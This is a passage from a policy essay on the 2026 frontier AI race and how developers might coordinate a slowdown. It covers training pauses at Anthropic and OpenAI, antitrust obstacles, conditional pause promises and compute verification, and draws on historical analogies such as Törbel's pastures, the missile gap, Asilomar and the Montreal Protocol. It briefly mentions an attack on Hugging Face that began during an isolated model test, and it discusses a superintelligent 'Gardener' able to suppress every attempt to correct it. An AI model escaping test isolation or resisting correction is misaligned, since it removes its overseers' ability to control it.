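The delay also did not make Anthropic slow by past standards. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR's estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If the central estimate is right, a year of work now brings as much progress on such tasks as two years did earlier. A year minus six weeks would still bring almost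 as much as 1.8 years did.

The clearest claim of lost ground concerns Mythos, which Anthropic held back from February to June. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing in October that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This supports the prediction that a developer who slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, although Amodei is the only source for the size of the loss. Anthropic remained in the race, however, and raised $81.3 billion from the public a month later.

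An article in the Financial Express illustrates the trap with a scenario in which OpenAI tests its next model for six more months while Anthropic or Google continues at full speed. Neither company's training pauses lasted nearly that long. The pauses suggest that a frontier developer can withstand a few weeks' delay alone, but they don't show whether it could withstand six months.

### Did anyone follow?

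A developer in a trust dilemma should slow down once it knows that its rivals have. Altman's promise to admit evaluators looks like conditional cooperation, since he made it after Amodei went first, but it may also have been good publicity. Amodei has said that rivals copy Anthropic's practices to compete for recruits, and a company that matched a popular promise to attract recruits might not match a delay that hurt its business.

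No developer publicly matched another's training pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on the third day of OpenAI's September pause, ten days after Amodei had called for a slower pace. But the press did not report the pause until several days into it, so Anthropic may not have known about it. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. Any company that had slowed down in response would have spent three weeks waiting for a rival that was already training again. Such delays matter in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms that learn late what their rivals are doing have less reason to stop.

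OpenAI complains of the same problem. It says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It has promised to publish regular figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, so that others can follow its progress. Pachocki concedes that companies calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. In its November statement, OpenAI also asked for common rules so that cautious developers would not be at a "competitive disadvantage" (quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*).

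Google showed no sign of joining the slowdown. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost on a partisan site, counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November. Constantin reports that the day before Amodei's second essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited Gemini's improvement to AI helping to develop itself, which Amodei wants to limit. Hassabis had supported Amodei in September, but his company's conduct is some evidence that his support carried little commitment.

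Releases are a poor measure of how fast companies are developing AI. A model that reaches customers in November may have finished most of its training months earlier, and delaying its release would not slow the research behind it. If Google or Anthropic had cut back its training in October, the effect might not appear in its releases until 2027. To judge the pace, outsiders would need to know how much computing power each company devotes to its next model.

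### Who lost ground?

If competition selects against caution, people and companies that refuse to race should be losing their places. Coxon's resignation shows how this can happen without anyone being fired. When a researcher leaves because his employer is moving too fast, the people who remain are on average more willing to continue. But one resignation is weak evidence of a trend, and Hubinger stated a similar fear and stayed. Coxon also probably publicized the danger more by leaving than he could have by staying.

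Investors did not visibly punish Anthropic either. Its shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning the delay made headlines. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can tell how investors judged the delay. Investors could also have learned of it a month earlier, when Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus on 26 October that it was delaying a new model by more than a month and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

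The year offers little evidence on whether a developer without a close rival would go slower. Alberto describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the two leaders, with the others unlikely to catch up. Neither could relax while the other was so close. They would have more room to slow down together, because the American lead over Chinese models is longer than the gap between the two companies. Amodei puts the American lead at 6 to 12 months at most.

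### The sceptics' case

David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, says that companies that say they want to slow down can do so without asking anyone. He regards their requests for government help as attempts to protect themselves from competition. Amodei replies that competition law could treat a joint slowdown as illegal collusion, so the companies need at least an exemption.

The events of 2026 show that Sacks is right about short delays, since OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training when they chose to. But six weeks is much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Similarly, Anthropic waits 14 days after training a more advanced model before using it to make future models more capable, but Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. He would exempt safety research, as Anthropic already does.

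A company in a trap would behave like this, doing a little alone and offering more if its rivals had to do the same. But a company using safety to hold back its competitors might also ask for a stricter law than it was willing to follow voluntarily. One way to tell the two apart is to ask who would lose most from the law. Anthropic estimates that Claude leads 26 per cent of its research work, so a long wait before it could use each new model would hurt it a good deal, perhaps more than it would hurt a rival that automates less.

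Aidan Gomez, who founded the smaller AI company Cohere, asks whether a few dominant Silicon Valley companies should write safety rules for the whole world. His objection holds even if Amodei is sincere. Tech Trenches points out that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford tests, evaluators and waiting periods much more easily than one trying to catch up. A law limited to developers at or near the frontier would spare most small companies but still burden any that got close.

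According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok replies to this charge that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas the debate about AI is taking place in public, before voters who distrust the industry. That is a fair description of Amodei's essays, but it fits less well with the 37-page draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting to Congress until it leaked in October. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have overridden some state rules on AI, including those on outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic then said it would revise that part, and in November Amodei argued that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

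Other critics think the warnings are advertising, since saying that a product could destroy the world implies that it is powerful. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic's warnings keep appearing close to model releases or financial events. The company published its June warning three days after it filed confidentially to sell shares, and Amodei announced the delay eleven days after the shares began trading. But almost anything Anthropic said that autumn would have fallen within a few weeks of such an event, because it released models on 22 September and 9 November, published its prospectus between those dates and listed its shares ten days after the second release.

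The charge also doesn't explain Coxon, who gave up stock options to warn people about his employer, or the break-ins, which embarrassed the companies responsible. The charge is stronger when applied to the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the training begin. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic postponed something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic alone will decide in January whether its security and alignment are good enough to start.

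Some critics think the companies are asking for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A leader who raced only because his rivals did would have reason to welcome a ban that applied to everyone. Amodei's objections to a pause suggest he would oppose such a ban, partly because he wants the technology to exist.

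## Earlier races and restraints

The pauses of 2026 are too recent to show whether AI developers can escape a trap for long. Some older competitions have ended, and people escaped several that had looked hopeless.

### Common land

Before Alexander's, the best-known description of such a trap was in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), by the ecologist Garrett Hardin. Hardin imagines a pasture open to every herdsman. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the profit from it but bears only a small part of the damage from overgrazing, so each keeps adding animals until they have destroyed the pasture. Hardin concludes that "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all," and his remedy is "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon." He begins the essay with the nuclear arms race, quoting two experts who thought that science and technology alone could not end it.

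The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people share resources in practice. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) describes Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people who own their fields privately but share the high pastures where their cows spend the summer. In 1483 the villagers formed an association to manage the shared land. A rule from 1517 allows each citizen to send up only as many cows as he can feed through the winter, and outsiders who buy land in the village get no grazing rights. Cheating is hard to hide because the village already counts the cows to work out each family's share of the summer's cheese. The local official who fines people for sending too many cows keeps half of each fine. The cattle owners elect the association's officials, and all citizens vote on the village statutes. The anthropologist Robert Netting found the 1517 rule still in force in the 1970s.

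Surviving records of fines from Castellón, in eastern Spain, show roughly how well people kept such rules. In the fifteenth century about a thousand farmers there took turns drawing water from canals. Ostrom estimates that they had 25,000 opportunities a year to take water illegally, and the records list about 200 cases, or 0.8 per cent. Even if the guards missed three out of four thefts, the rate would be only 3.2 per cent. The usual fine was a few pennies, although stolen water could save a season's crop.

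Ostrom attributes this to the farmers watching one another as well as paying guards. In nearby Valencia, a farmer waiting for his turn could see whether the people ahead of him were cheating, and so whether enough others were obeying the rules to make it worth obeying them himself. This is how people behave in a trust dilemma, where a small penalty can be enough if everyone expects the others to cooperate. Ostrom (2009) adds in *Beyond Markets and States* that letting people talk to one another reduces overuse, even where game theory predicts that talk will make no difference.

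Hardin (1998), in *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, calls leaving out the word "unmanaged" the weightiest mistake in his original essay. He had described what happens on a pasture without rules, and Ostrom had described people who made some. Her successful cases met seven conditions, and the larger ones also met an eighth. AI developers meet few of them:

| Ostrom's condition | Frontier AI in 2026 |
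|---|---|
| **Clear limits on who may use the resource** | Few developers, but anyone with enough money and chips can join |
| **Rules that suit local conditions** | Each company has its own safety policy, and no shared rule limits the pace |
| **Users can help change the rules** | Companies write their own policies and lobby over laws |
| **Monitors who are users or answer to them** | Outside evaluators at Anthropic, but none covering the whole industry |
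| **Penalties that grow with the offense** | No set penalties for breaking a voluntary promise |
| **Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes** | None between developers |
| **Governments let users organize** | Competition law may forbid a joint slowdown |
| **Several connected levels of organization** | Company policies, a White House accord and US–China talks, with few links between them |

The villagers also expected their grandchildren to farm the same land, so they had reason to protect a reputation for honesty. A developer that expects one decisive victory within a few years has less reason to care about its reputation. Overgrazing is also gradual and visible, which gives a village time to correct bad rules.

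Ostrom chose these cases because they had lasted, so they can't show how often people manage to protect a shared resource. She also examined failures and calls her list of conditions speculative.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of a missile that could reach the United States, and soon afterward it launched the first two artificial satellites. American leaders feared a surprise attack that would destroy their bombers on the ground. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted to look stronger than he was, and in February 1959 he said his country was mass-producing long-range missiles. John F. Kennedy made the supposed Soviet lead, known as the "missile gap", an issue in his 1960 campaign for president.

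Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a history written for the CIA, compare an American intelligence estimate of February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have:

| Middle of | Joint estimate | Air Force estimate | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1960** | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| **1961** | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
| **1962** | 250–350 | 385 | 38 |
| **1963** | 350–450 | 640 | 91 |

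The analysts had watched the Soviets repeatedly test their first long-range missile and assumed they would deploy it widely. But the missile was cumbersome and couldn't hold its fuel for long, so Soviet leaders built only a few and waited for a better design.

Signs of the mistake were visible at the time. By April 1960 analysts had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed none outside the test range. Roland Inlow of the CIA calculated that a large missile force might take as many as 500,000 construction workers, whose activity would be hard to miss. The Air Force concluded that the evidence existed and the United States was failing to find it. Its budget depended partly on the Soviet threat, and Parkinson and Potter observe that the disagreements in the next estimate suited each military service's short-term interests.

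American satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960, and the following spring a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, told the CIA and the British that Khrushchev was bluffing. This evidence led to a new estimate in September 1961, reproduced in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), that the Soviets then had between 10 and 25 long-range missile launchers. The Air Force still thought there were about 50. American allies were in real danger, because the Soviets also had an estimated 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe.

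Better information corrected the mistake but did not end the race. The United States went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In a later estimate published by the State Department, American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have 205 to 235 long-range launchers in mid-1964. By October 1972 they put the number at 1,527. The American buildup probably encouraged the Soviet one but was not its only cause, since analysts had already concluded in the 1961 estimate that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers.

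Americans who believe that China is sprinting toward superintelligence could ask Inlow's question and work out how many chips, power stations and engineers a sprint would need. If they can't find that many, they should be less confident that the sprint has begun.

### Limits on what satellites could count

The same satellites later made arms control possible. In 1972 the two countries froze the number of long-range missile launchers each had and limited their defenses against missiles. Each relied mainly on its own satellites to check the other's compliance and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. By then the Soviet Union had caught up in missile numbers, so neither side had to accept obvious weakness.

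The freeze did not cover warheads, which satellites could not count. Both countries put several warheads on each missile, and their arsenals kept growing. Going further required inspectors on the ground. Under a 1987 treaty, the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 shorter- and medium-range missiles, with inspectors from each side watching the other. In 1991, the two countries agreed to reduce their long-range forces.

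These treaties lasted only as long as both governments wanted them. The United States left the treaty on missile defenses in 2002. It left the 1987 treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of breaking it. The last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces expired in February 2026.

Satellite images can show a large data center, but not whether the computers inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A limit on computing power might also lead developers to work harder on better algorithms, much as the limit on launchers left the superpowers free to add warheads.

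### The pause in genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumors in animals into a bacterium related to one that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment.

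In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses. The following February about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that some experiments should wait, but that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the danger, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into rules for the researchers it funded.

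The competitors wanted to be first to make a discovery, but Berg later wrote that they all observed the pause. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, and most depended on public money. A scientist who broke the pause could get credit for a discovery only by publishing it, which would reveal the breach. An AI developer, by contrast, can profit from a training run without describing it to anyone.

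The pause was also short, and no industry yet existed to oppose it. Genentech, the first company built on the new methods, started in 1976, and several groups were soon competing to copy the gene for insulin, a valuable drug. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used carrier DNA that the National Institutes of Health had not yet approved. The team destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material, but other scientists and the Senate learned of the breach only later that year. The timing is consistent with competition having caused the breach, but one case doesn't prove it.

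From 1979 the authorities relaxed the rules as experience suggested that scientists had overestimated the danger. Researchers had gained this experience through small, contained experiments. AI developers also test models in isolation, but the attack on Hugging Face began in such a test.

### The chemicals that destroyed ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, safe to handle and useful in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Every country would suffer from the damage, whoever caused it. In his Econlib encyclopedia entry, *Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin lists ozone loss, along with acid rain and the greenhouse effect, among the results of treating the air as a common dump.

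In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required richer countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Those countries later agreed to stop using them almost completely by 1996. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the protocol.

Protecting the ozone layer was never much of a prisoner's dilemma for the United States. Its environmental agency calculated that preventing skin cancer would be worth far more than replacing CFCs would cost, even if the country acted alone. Poorer countries had less to gain, so the Montreal Protocol gave them ten extra years and, from 1990, money to help them switch. It also restricted CFC trade with countries that stayed outside, so a holdout stood to lose more trade as more countries joined. Under a similar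 rule, Mike would have lost customers by refusing to sign the Filter Pact in Alexander's example of the polluted lake, where he gained by refusing.

Companies' interests changed in a similar way. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had slowed its search for substitutes around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely. It supported international limits in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs. A common rule would create a market for its more expensive substitutes and keep foreign competitors from undercutting them. With substitutes, companies could give up CFCs and still sell refrigerators. An AI developer that gave up building more capable models would have no full substitute for them, although safer or more specialized systems might replace some.

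Scientists could also check compliance by measuring gases in the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and a year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. Detection took about six years, but ozone damage builds up slowly enough for a late correction to help.

### A treaty that one side secretly broke

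The treaty banning biological weapons took effect in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. The Soviet Union had helped write it, but was already expanding a secret program that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian producer of drugs and vaccines. Its scientists used the new genetic methods to try to make germs more dangerous.

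In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons program was only after one of its leading scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the program existed.

The Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons even after the United States gave them up in 1969. Some people in the Soviet program said afterwards that they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The Biological Weapons Convention provided for no inspections that could have shown them otherwise, and inspectors might have struggled to tell anyway, because a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory. Research on dangerous AI abilities can likewise look much like ordinary product development.

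The United States continued to forgo biological weapons even though the Soviets cheated on the ban. It could do without them because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. An AI developer that fears a rival's breakthrough may not think it has a comparable deterrent.

### What a few cases can show

Having few participants was not enough to produce restraint. The nuclear race and the secret Soviet program each involved only two main rivals, and one rival cheated when nobody could check. CFC producers and the early genetic engineers were also few, but their breaches were likely to be discovered, and restraint did not threaten their survival. There are few frontier AI developers too, but outsiders can see only part of what they do, and some of them think that falling behind could ruin them.

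Nobody can calculate a success rate from these cases, because there is no agreed list of past races and each side of the debate over slowing AI can choose the examples that suit it. People who want to slow AI down tend to cite Asilomar and Montreal, while those who doubt that it would work can cite the Soviet weapons program. Survivors will also tend to find that arms races end well, because a race that ended in nuclear war would leave far fewer people to study it. This weakens Ricón's reply, on Nintil, to Alexander's pessimism about arms races, which is that the Cold War was a massive one and "we're still around."

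AI is also worth much more to the companies that would have to hold back. CFCs made up about 2 per cent of DuPont's sales, and in 1974 genetic engineering had no products. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on AI for nearly all their revenue.

The older cases also moved more slowly. American intelligence took about four years to correct its mistake about Soviet missiles, and governments took thirteen years to go from the first warning about CFCs to a treaty. In his warning about swarms of AI agents, Amodei allowed only 6 to 12 months.

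## Ways out and what each assumes

A remedy for the AI race can be useless or harmful if it assumes the wrong cause. If competition forces developers to race, the way out is to change the competition. If ambitious leaders or impatient investors keep the race going, someone has to restrain them, and an agreement among companies may only give them more power.

### One power over everyone

Alexander's own remedy, the Gardener, would end competition altogether. It assumes his gloomiest diagnosis, that selection eventually defeats every weaker form of coordination.

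It would also give one ruler permanent power. Human tyrants die, but a machine able to suppress every rival could also suppress every attempt to correct it. Alexander answers that competition would otherwise destroy everything people value, so even a risky escape is worth trying. His answer depends on a forecast about the distant future, which is a weak reason to take the risk in the next few years.

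Trying to build a Gardener also worsens the trap, since each developer that trusts only its own values has a reason to build one first. A single international project would avoid this if every state joined, and the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues gives the idea some support, because in it a race with more competitors is more dangerous. But a state that stayed outside could restart the race, and the people running the project would hold the power that everyone had feared a rival would gain.

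Rulers face competition too, although Alexander describes a monarch as someone who has permanently won every contest. In "The Dictator's Handbook" (2011), the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith argue that real dictators depend on generals, officials and other backers, and must keep rewarding them better than a challenger would, leaving the public with what remains. A superintelligence with an army of robots could do without backers. That would free it from this competition but also remove the last check on its power.

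### Binding rules

A law can penalize any developer that defects. This works in a prisoner's dilemma, where promises fail, and in a trust dilemma it gives each developer a reason to expect the others to be cautious. It can also restrain a leading developer that would race even without rivals. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes Amodei as favoring regulation because it covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

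California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. Both mostly hold a company to its own promises. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, whether or not they have promised to. The European Commission can also order a model off the market.

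SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The EU can fine a developer 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or about $2 billion for Anthropic at the same rate. Even so, if a company that size thought regulators would catch only half of all violations, its expected fine would be about $1 billion, and a breach worth $1.5 billion would still be profitable. None of these laws limits how fast a company develops AI.

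In June 2026 Anthropic proposed stricter federal rules. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, they would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Outsiders would test the models for four dangers, including automated AI research, and a government agency could block or withdraw a model. By November Amodei wanted the government to be able to block training and internal use as well, according to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). A company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, so a rule that covered only releases would leave much of the race unregulated.

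Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that a constraint Anthropic accepts for itself becomes an advantage once the state imposes it on competitors. It cites the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists", which refers to bans on Sunday liquor sales that satisfied Baptists' moral convictions and also increased bootleggers' profits. The revenue and spending thresholds partly answer this objection by exempting small companies. A rule that helps its sponsor can also help the public, as limits on CFCs helped both DuPont and the public. Legislators can adopt Anthropic's idea and still have people with no stake in the company write the details.

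Legislation is slow, however. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

### Agreements among companies

Companies might agree on limits sooner than Congress could pass them. In a trust dilemma, a believable agreement could be enough, but it would not restrain a leader who refused to sign. In September, Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on their pace (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

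In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explains why a joint pause might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons, and a joint pause could count as such an agreement. Even if a court did consider the reasons, safety might not persuade it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that price competition would endanger the public. A company that lost such a case could owe three times the damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials chose not to.

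The legal risk depends on how developers arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger.

| Form of pause | Antitrust risk | Why a developer would expect its rivals to stop |
|---|---|---|
| **Each developer decides alone** | Low | Public pressure only |
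| **Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor** | Uncertain | The auditor tests models and triggers pauses |
| **Developers sign an agreement with one another** | High | The agreement can include inspection and penalties |
| **A law requires the pause** | Very low | The government enforces it |

The terms that would make a private pause reliable are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. Public promises carry a similar legal risk. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged pact to slow AI. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. In a trust dilemma, each side learns from such statements that the other is willing to cooperate.

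Many people distrust the request for an antitrust waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse. Lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies have asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. A Law360 headline, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, suggests the administration has the same worry. Companies allowed to discuss how fast to improve their products could also easily start discussing prices.

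A narrow waiver could reduce that danger. It could cover tests and training limits but not prices or customers, require an official at every meeting, and expire after a year or two. Felstead, who opposes a general exemption, also wants a narrow mechanism with conditions against ordinary collusion. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Constantin (2026) points out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that an American waiver would not settle the question under European competition law.

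OpenAI's Chris Lehane says the companies don't need a waiver to work together on safety, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. He may be right about some kinds of cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) discusses joint safety tests, shared information and pooled resources, none of which has to limit anyone's output. But those measures would not slow the race. Felstead thinks the cleanest way to get a pause is a law that requires it, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but he thinks Congress is unlikely to pass such a law soon.

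### "We stop if you stop"

A developer can also make its restraint depend on its rivals'. Suppose two developers, A and B, each earn 4 a month if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but B's best choice depends on what A has promised, assuming A keeps its word:

| A's promise | B gets by stopping | B gets by racing | B's best choice |
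|---|---|---|---|
| **None, and A races** | 0 | 2 | Race |
| **To stop whatever B does** | 4 | 5 | Race |
| **To stop if B stops** | 4 | 2 | Stop |

If A stopped unconditionally, B would be tempted to take advantage. A's promise to stop only if B does makes stopping B's best choice, because B can no longer race alone.

But once B has stopped, A could cheat by racing in secret and earn 5 a month. Suppose the pause lasts a year and B starts racing again as soon as it finds out. If B finds out after *d* months, A earns 5*d* + 2(12 − *d*) by cheating, compared with 48 by keeping its word. A gains by cheating only if B takes more than eight months to notice. If racing alone were worth 12 a month, B would have to notice within about ten weeks. And if a single breakthrough would decide the contest, B might learn of the cheating too late to respond.

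Two developers who each promise to slow down if the other does can also both keep racing while they wait for each other. The developers need a common starting date, or something like Ricón's contract for the lake, which binds nobody until everyone has signed. Felstead reports that in June Anthropic said "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic named no date and stated only an expectation, which is weaker than a promise.

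An agreement to stop that requires everyone to join gives each company a veto. If four rivals are each 90 per cent likely to join, and decide independently, the chance that all four join is 66 per cent. A developer could instead promise to stop once its closest rivals had stopped, and accept that slower ones would catch up a little. Any conditional promise assumes that developers would rather all stop than all race. It also tests that assumption, because a leader who rejects a fair, verifiable offer can no longer give his rivals as the reason he keeps racing.

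### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei regards embedded evaluators as the key to verifying a slowdown. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims. Their reports might be enough in a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma someone also has to penalize a company that breaks its promise.

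Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff, but the precedent is mixed. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the US Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had found serious problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

Critics also question the evaluators' independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative says some of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy. That foundation's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The magazine adds that Anthropic will pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. A public body could instead charge every developer a fee and choose the evaluators, so that no company could drop an evaluator that criticized it.

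Inspection can reveal who is ahead, which may lead companies in a close race to act more recklessly. Evaluators could reduce this danger by telling rivals only whether a company has stayed within a limit, not how capable its models are.

### Limits that countries can check

An international limit on large training runs would need inspectors who could find violations before a cheating state gained much from them. Such a limit assumes that governments are in a trap but could accept limits if they could verify each other's compliance.

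Advanced chips are a natural thing to monitor because few companies can make them, and training a frontier model takes huge numbers of them and a lot of electricity. In "What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?" (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Developers would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would compare the snapshots with the records. Inspectors would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

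The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that the 1963 treaty on nuclear tests banned only tests that countries could detect from a distance, and left out underground tests. Amodei wants a speed limit on AI that improves itself, modeled on the limits on nuclear missiles, but nobody can measure from outside how fast an AI improves itself. Governments could limit computing power instead, although Amodei concedes that limits on such inputs may be "gameable". If researchers halved the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, a training run at a fixed limit would achieve eight times as much after two years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, or it would only slow the race.

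Amodei proposes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. He also wants the United States to increase its lead by restricting chip sales. The New Indian Express sees a tension between slowing down and pulling ahead, which the formulas of Roussel and colleagues illustrate. In their winner-takes-all example with little uncertainty, doubling the leader's advantage from 0.2 to 0.4 makes the leader willing to pause even if losing control of AI would be no worse than losing the race. But the state behind becomes harder to persuade, pausing only if losing control would be at least 4.1 times as bad as a safe victory would be good, up from 3.6. Chip restrictions could therefore make the United States more willing to pause without persuading China to do the same. Sharing evidence of accidents might do more to change China's mind.

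### Helping cautious developers to spread

In Wilberg's evolutionary model, described in *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner’s Dilemmas*, a remedy lasts only if it changes selection so that cooperators outgrow defectors and the remedy spreads. Wilberg discusses such remedies in two later posts. Persuading more people to cooperate has no lasting effect, because their share soon shrinks again. One treaty or one reformed company changes too little, because everyone else keeps playing the same game.

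Repeated dealings can have this effect if another round is likely enough. Wilberg therefore favors long-term relationships, open records of how each party has behaved, and slowing the process down to leave time for more rounds.

Cooperators can also gain by finding one another. Hamilton's rule, which comes from biology, states that cooperation spreads when

*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the cost of cooperating, *b* is the benefit to the partner, and *r* is the chance that a cooperator's partner also cooperates minus the chance that a defector's partner does. Suppose sharing a safety discovery costs a developer $1 million and is worth $4 million to the developer that receives it. Sharing then spreads if *r* is above 25 per cent. If 60 per cent of a sharer's partners also share, compared with 30 per cent of a non-sharer's, *r* is 30 per cent and sharing spreads.

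Customers and recruits can help by choosing developers with good safety records. Amodei calls this way of influencing rivals the "Race to the Top". He admits that it works best for the company in the lead, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks it isn't worth running both this race and the race for the lead, partly because Amodei concedes that the method still works from second place. The method also requires customers and recruits to have a choice of developers, so merging developers to reduce the number of racers would weaken it.

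Refusing to deal with a reckless developer offers no protection if its accident would harm everyone. Wilberg accepts that his remedies probably work less well against such shared dangers. Someone then has to punish recklessness directly, but punishing takes effort, and everyone would rather leave it to somebody else. A regulator that kept part of its fines, like the official in Törbel, would have a motive to punish, though it might pursue easy fines instead of serious dangers.

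### Coordination as engineering

Ngo advises treating coordination as engineering, in which a good idea is only the start. More than half a century passed between the first commercial steam engines and James Watt's improved design. A workable slowdown would similarly need an agreed definition of a training run, a safe way to report accidents, someone to settle disputes, and small trials to find the flaws. Its designers would also have to secure it as they would a computer system, because somebody will try to turn it into a cartel or a tool for control.

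This approach assumes no particular cause of the race, but it takes time, and Amodei warned that there were only months. The best reply is that many of the parts are useful on their own. The same form for reporting accidents could be used in a company agreement, a national law and the channel between Washington and Beijing, so the people designing it don't need to know in advance which of these will succeed.

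### If leaders or investors are the cause

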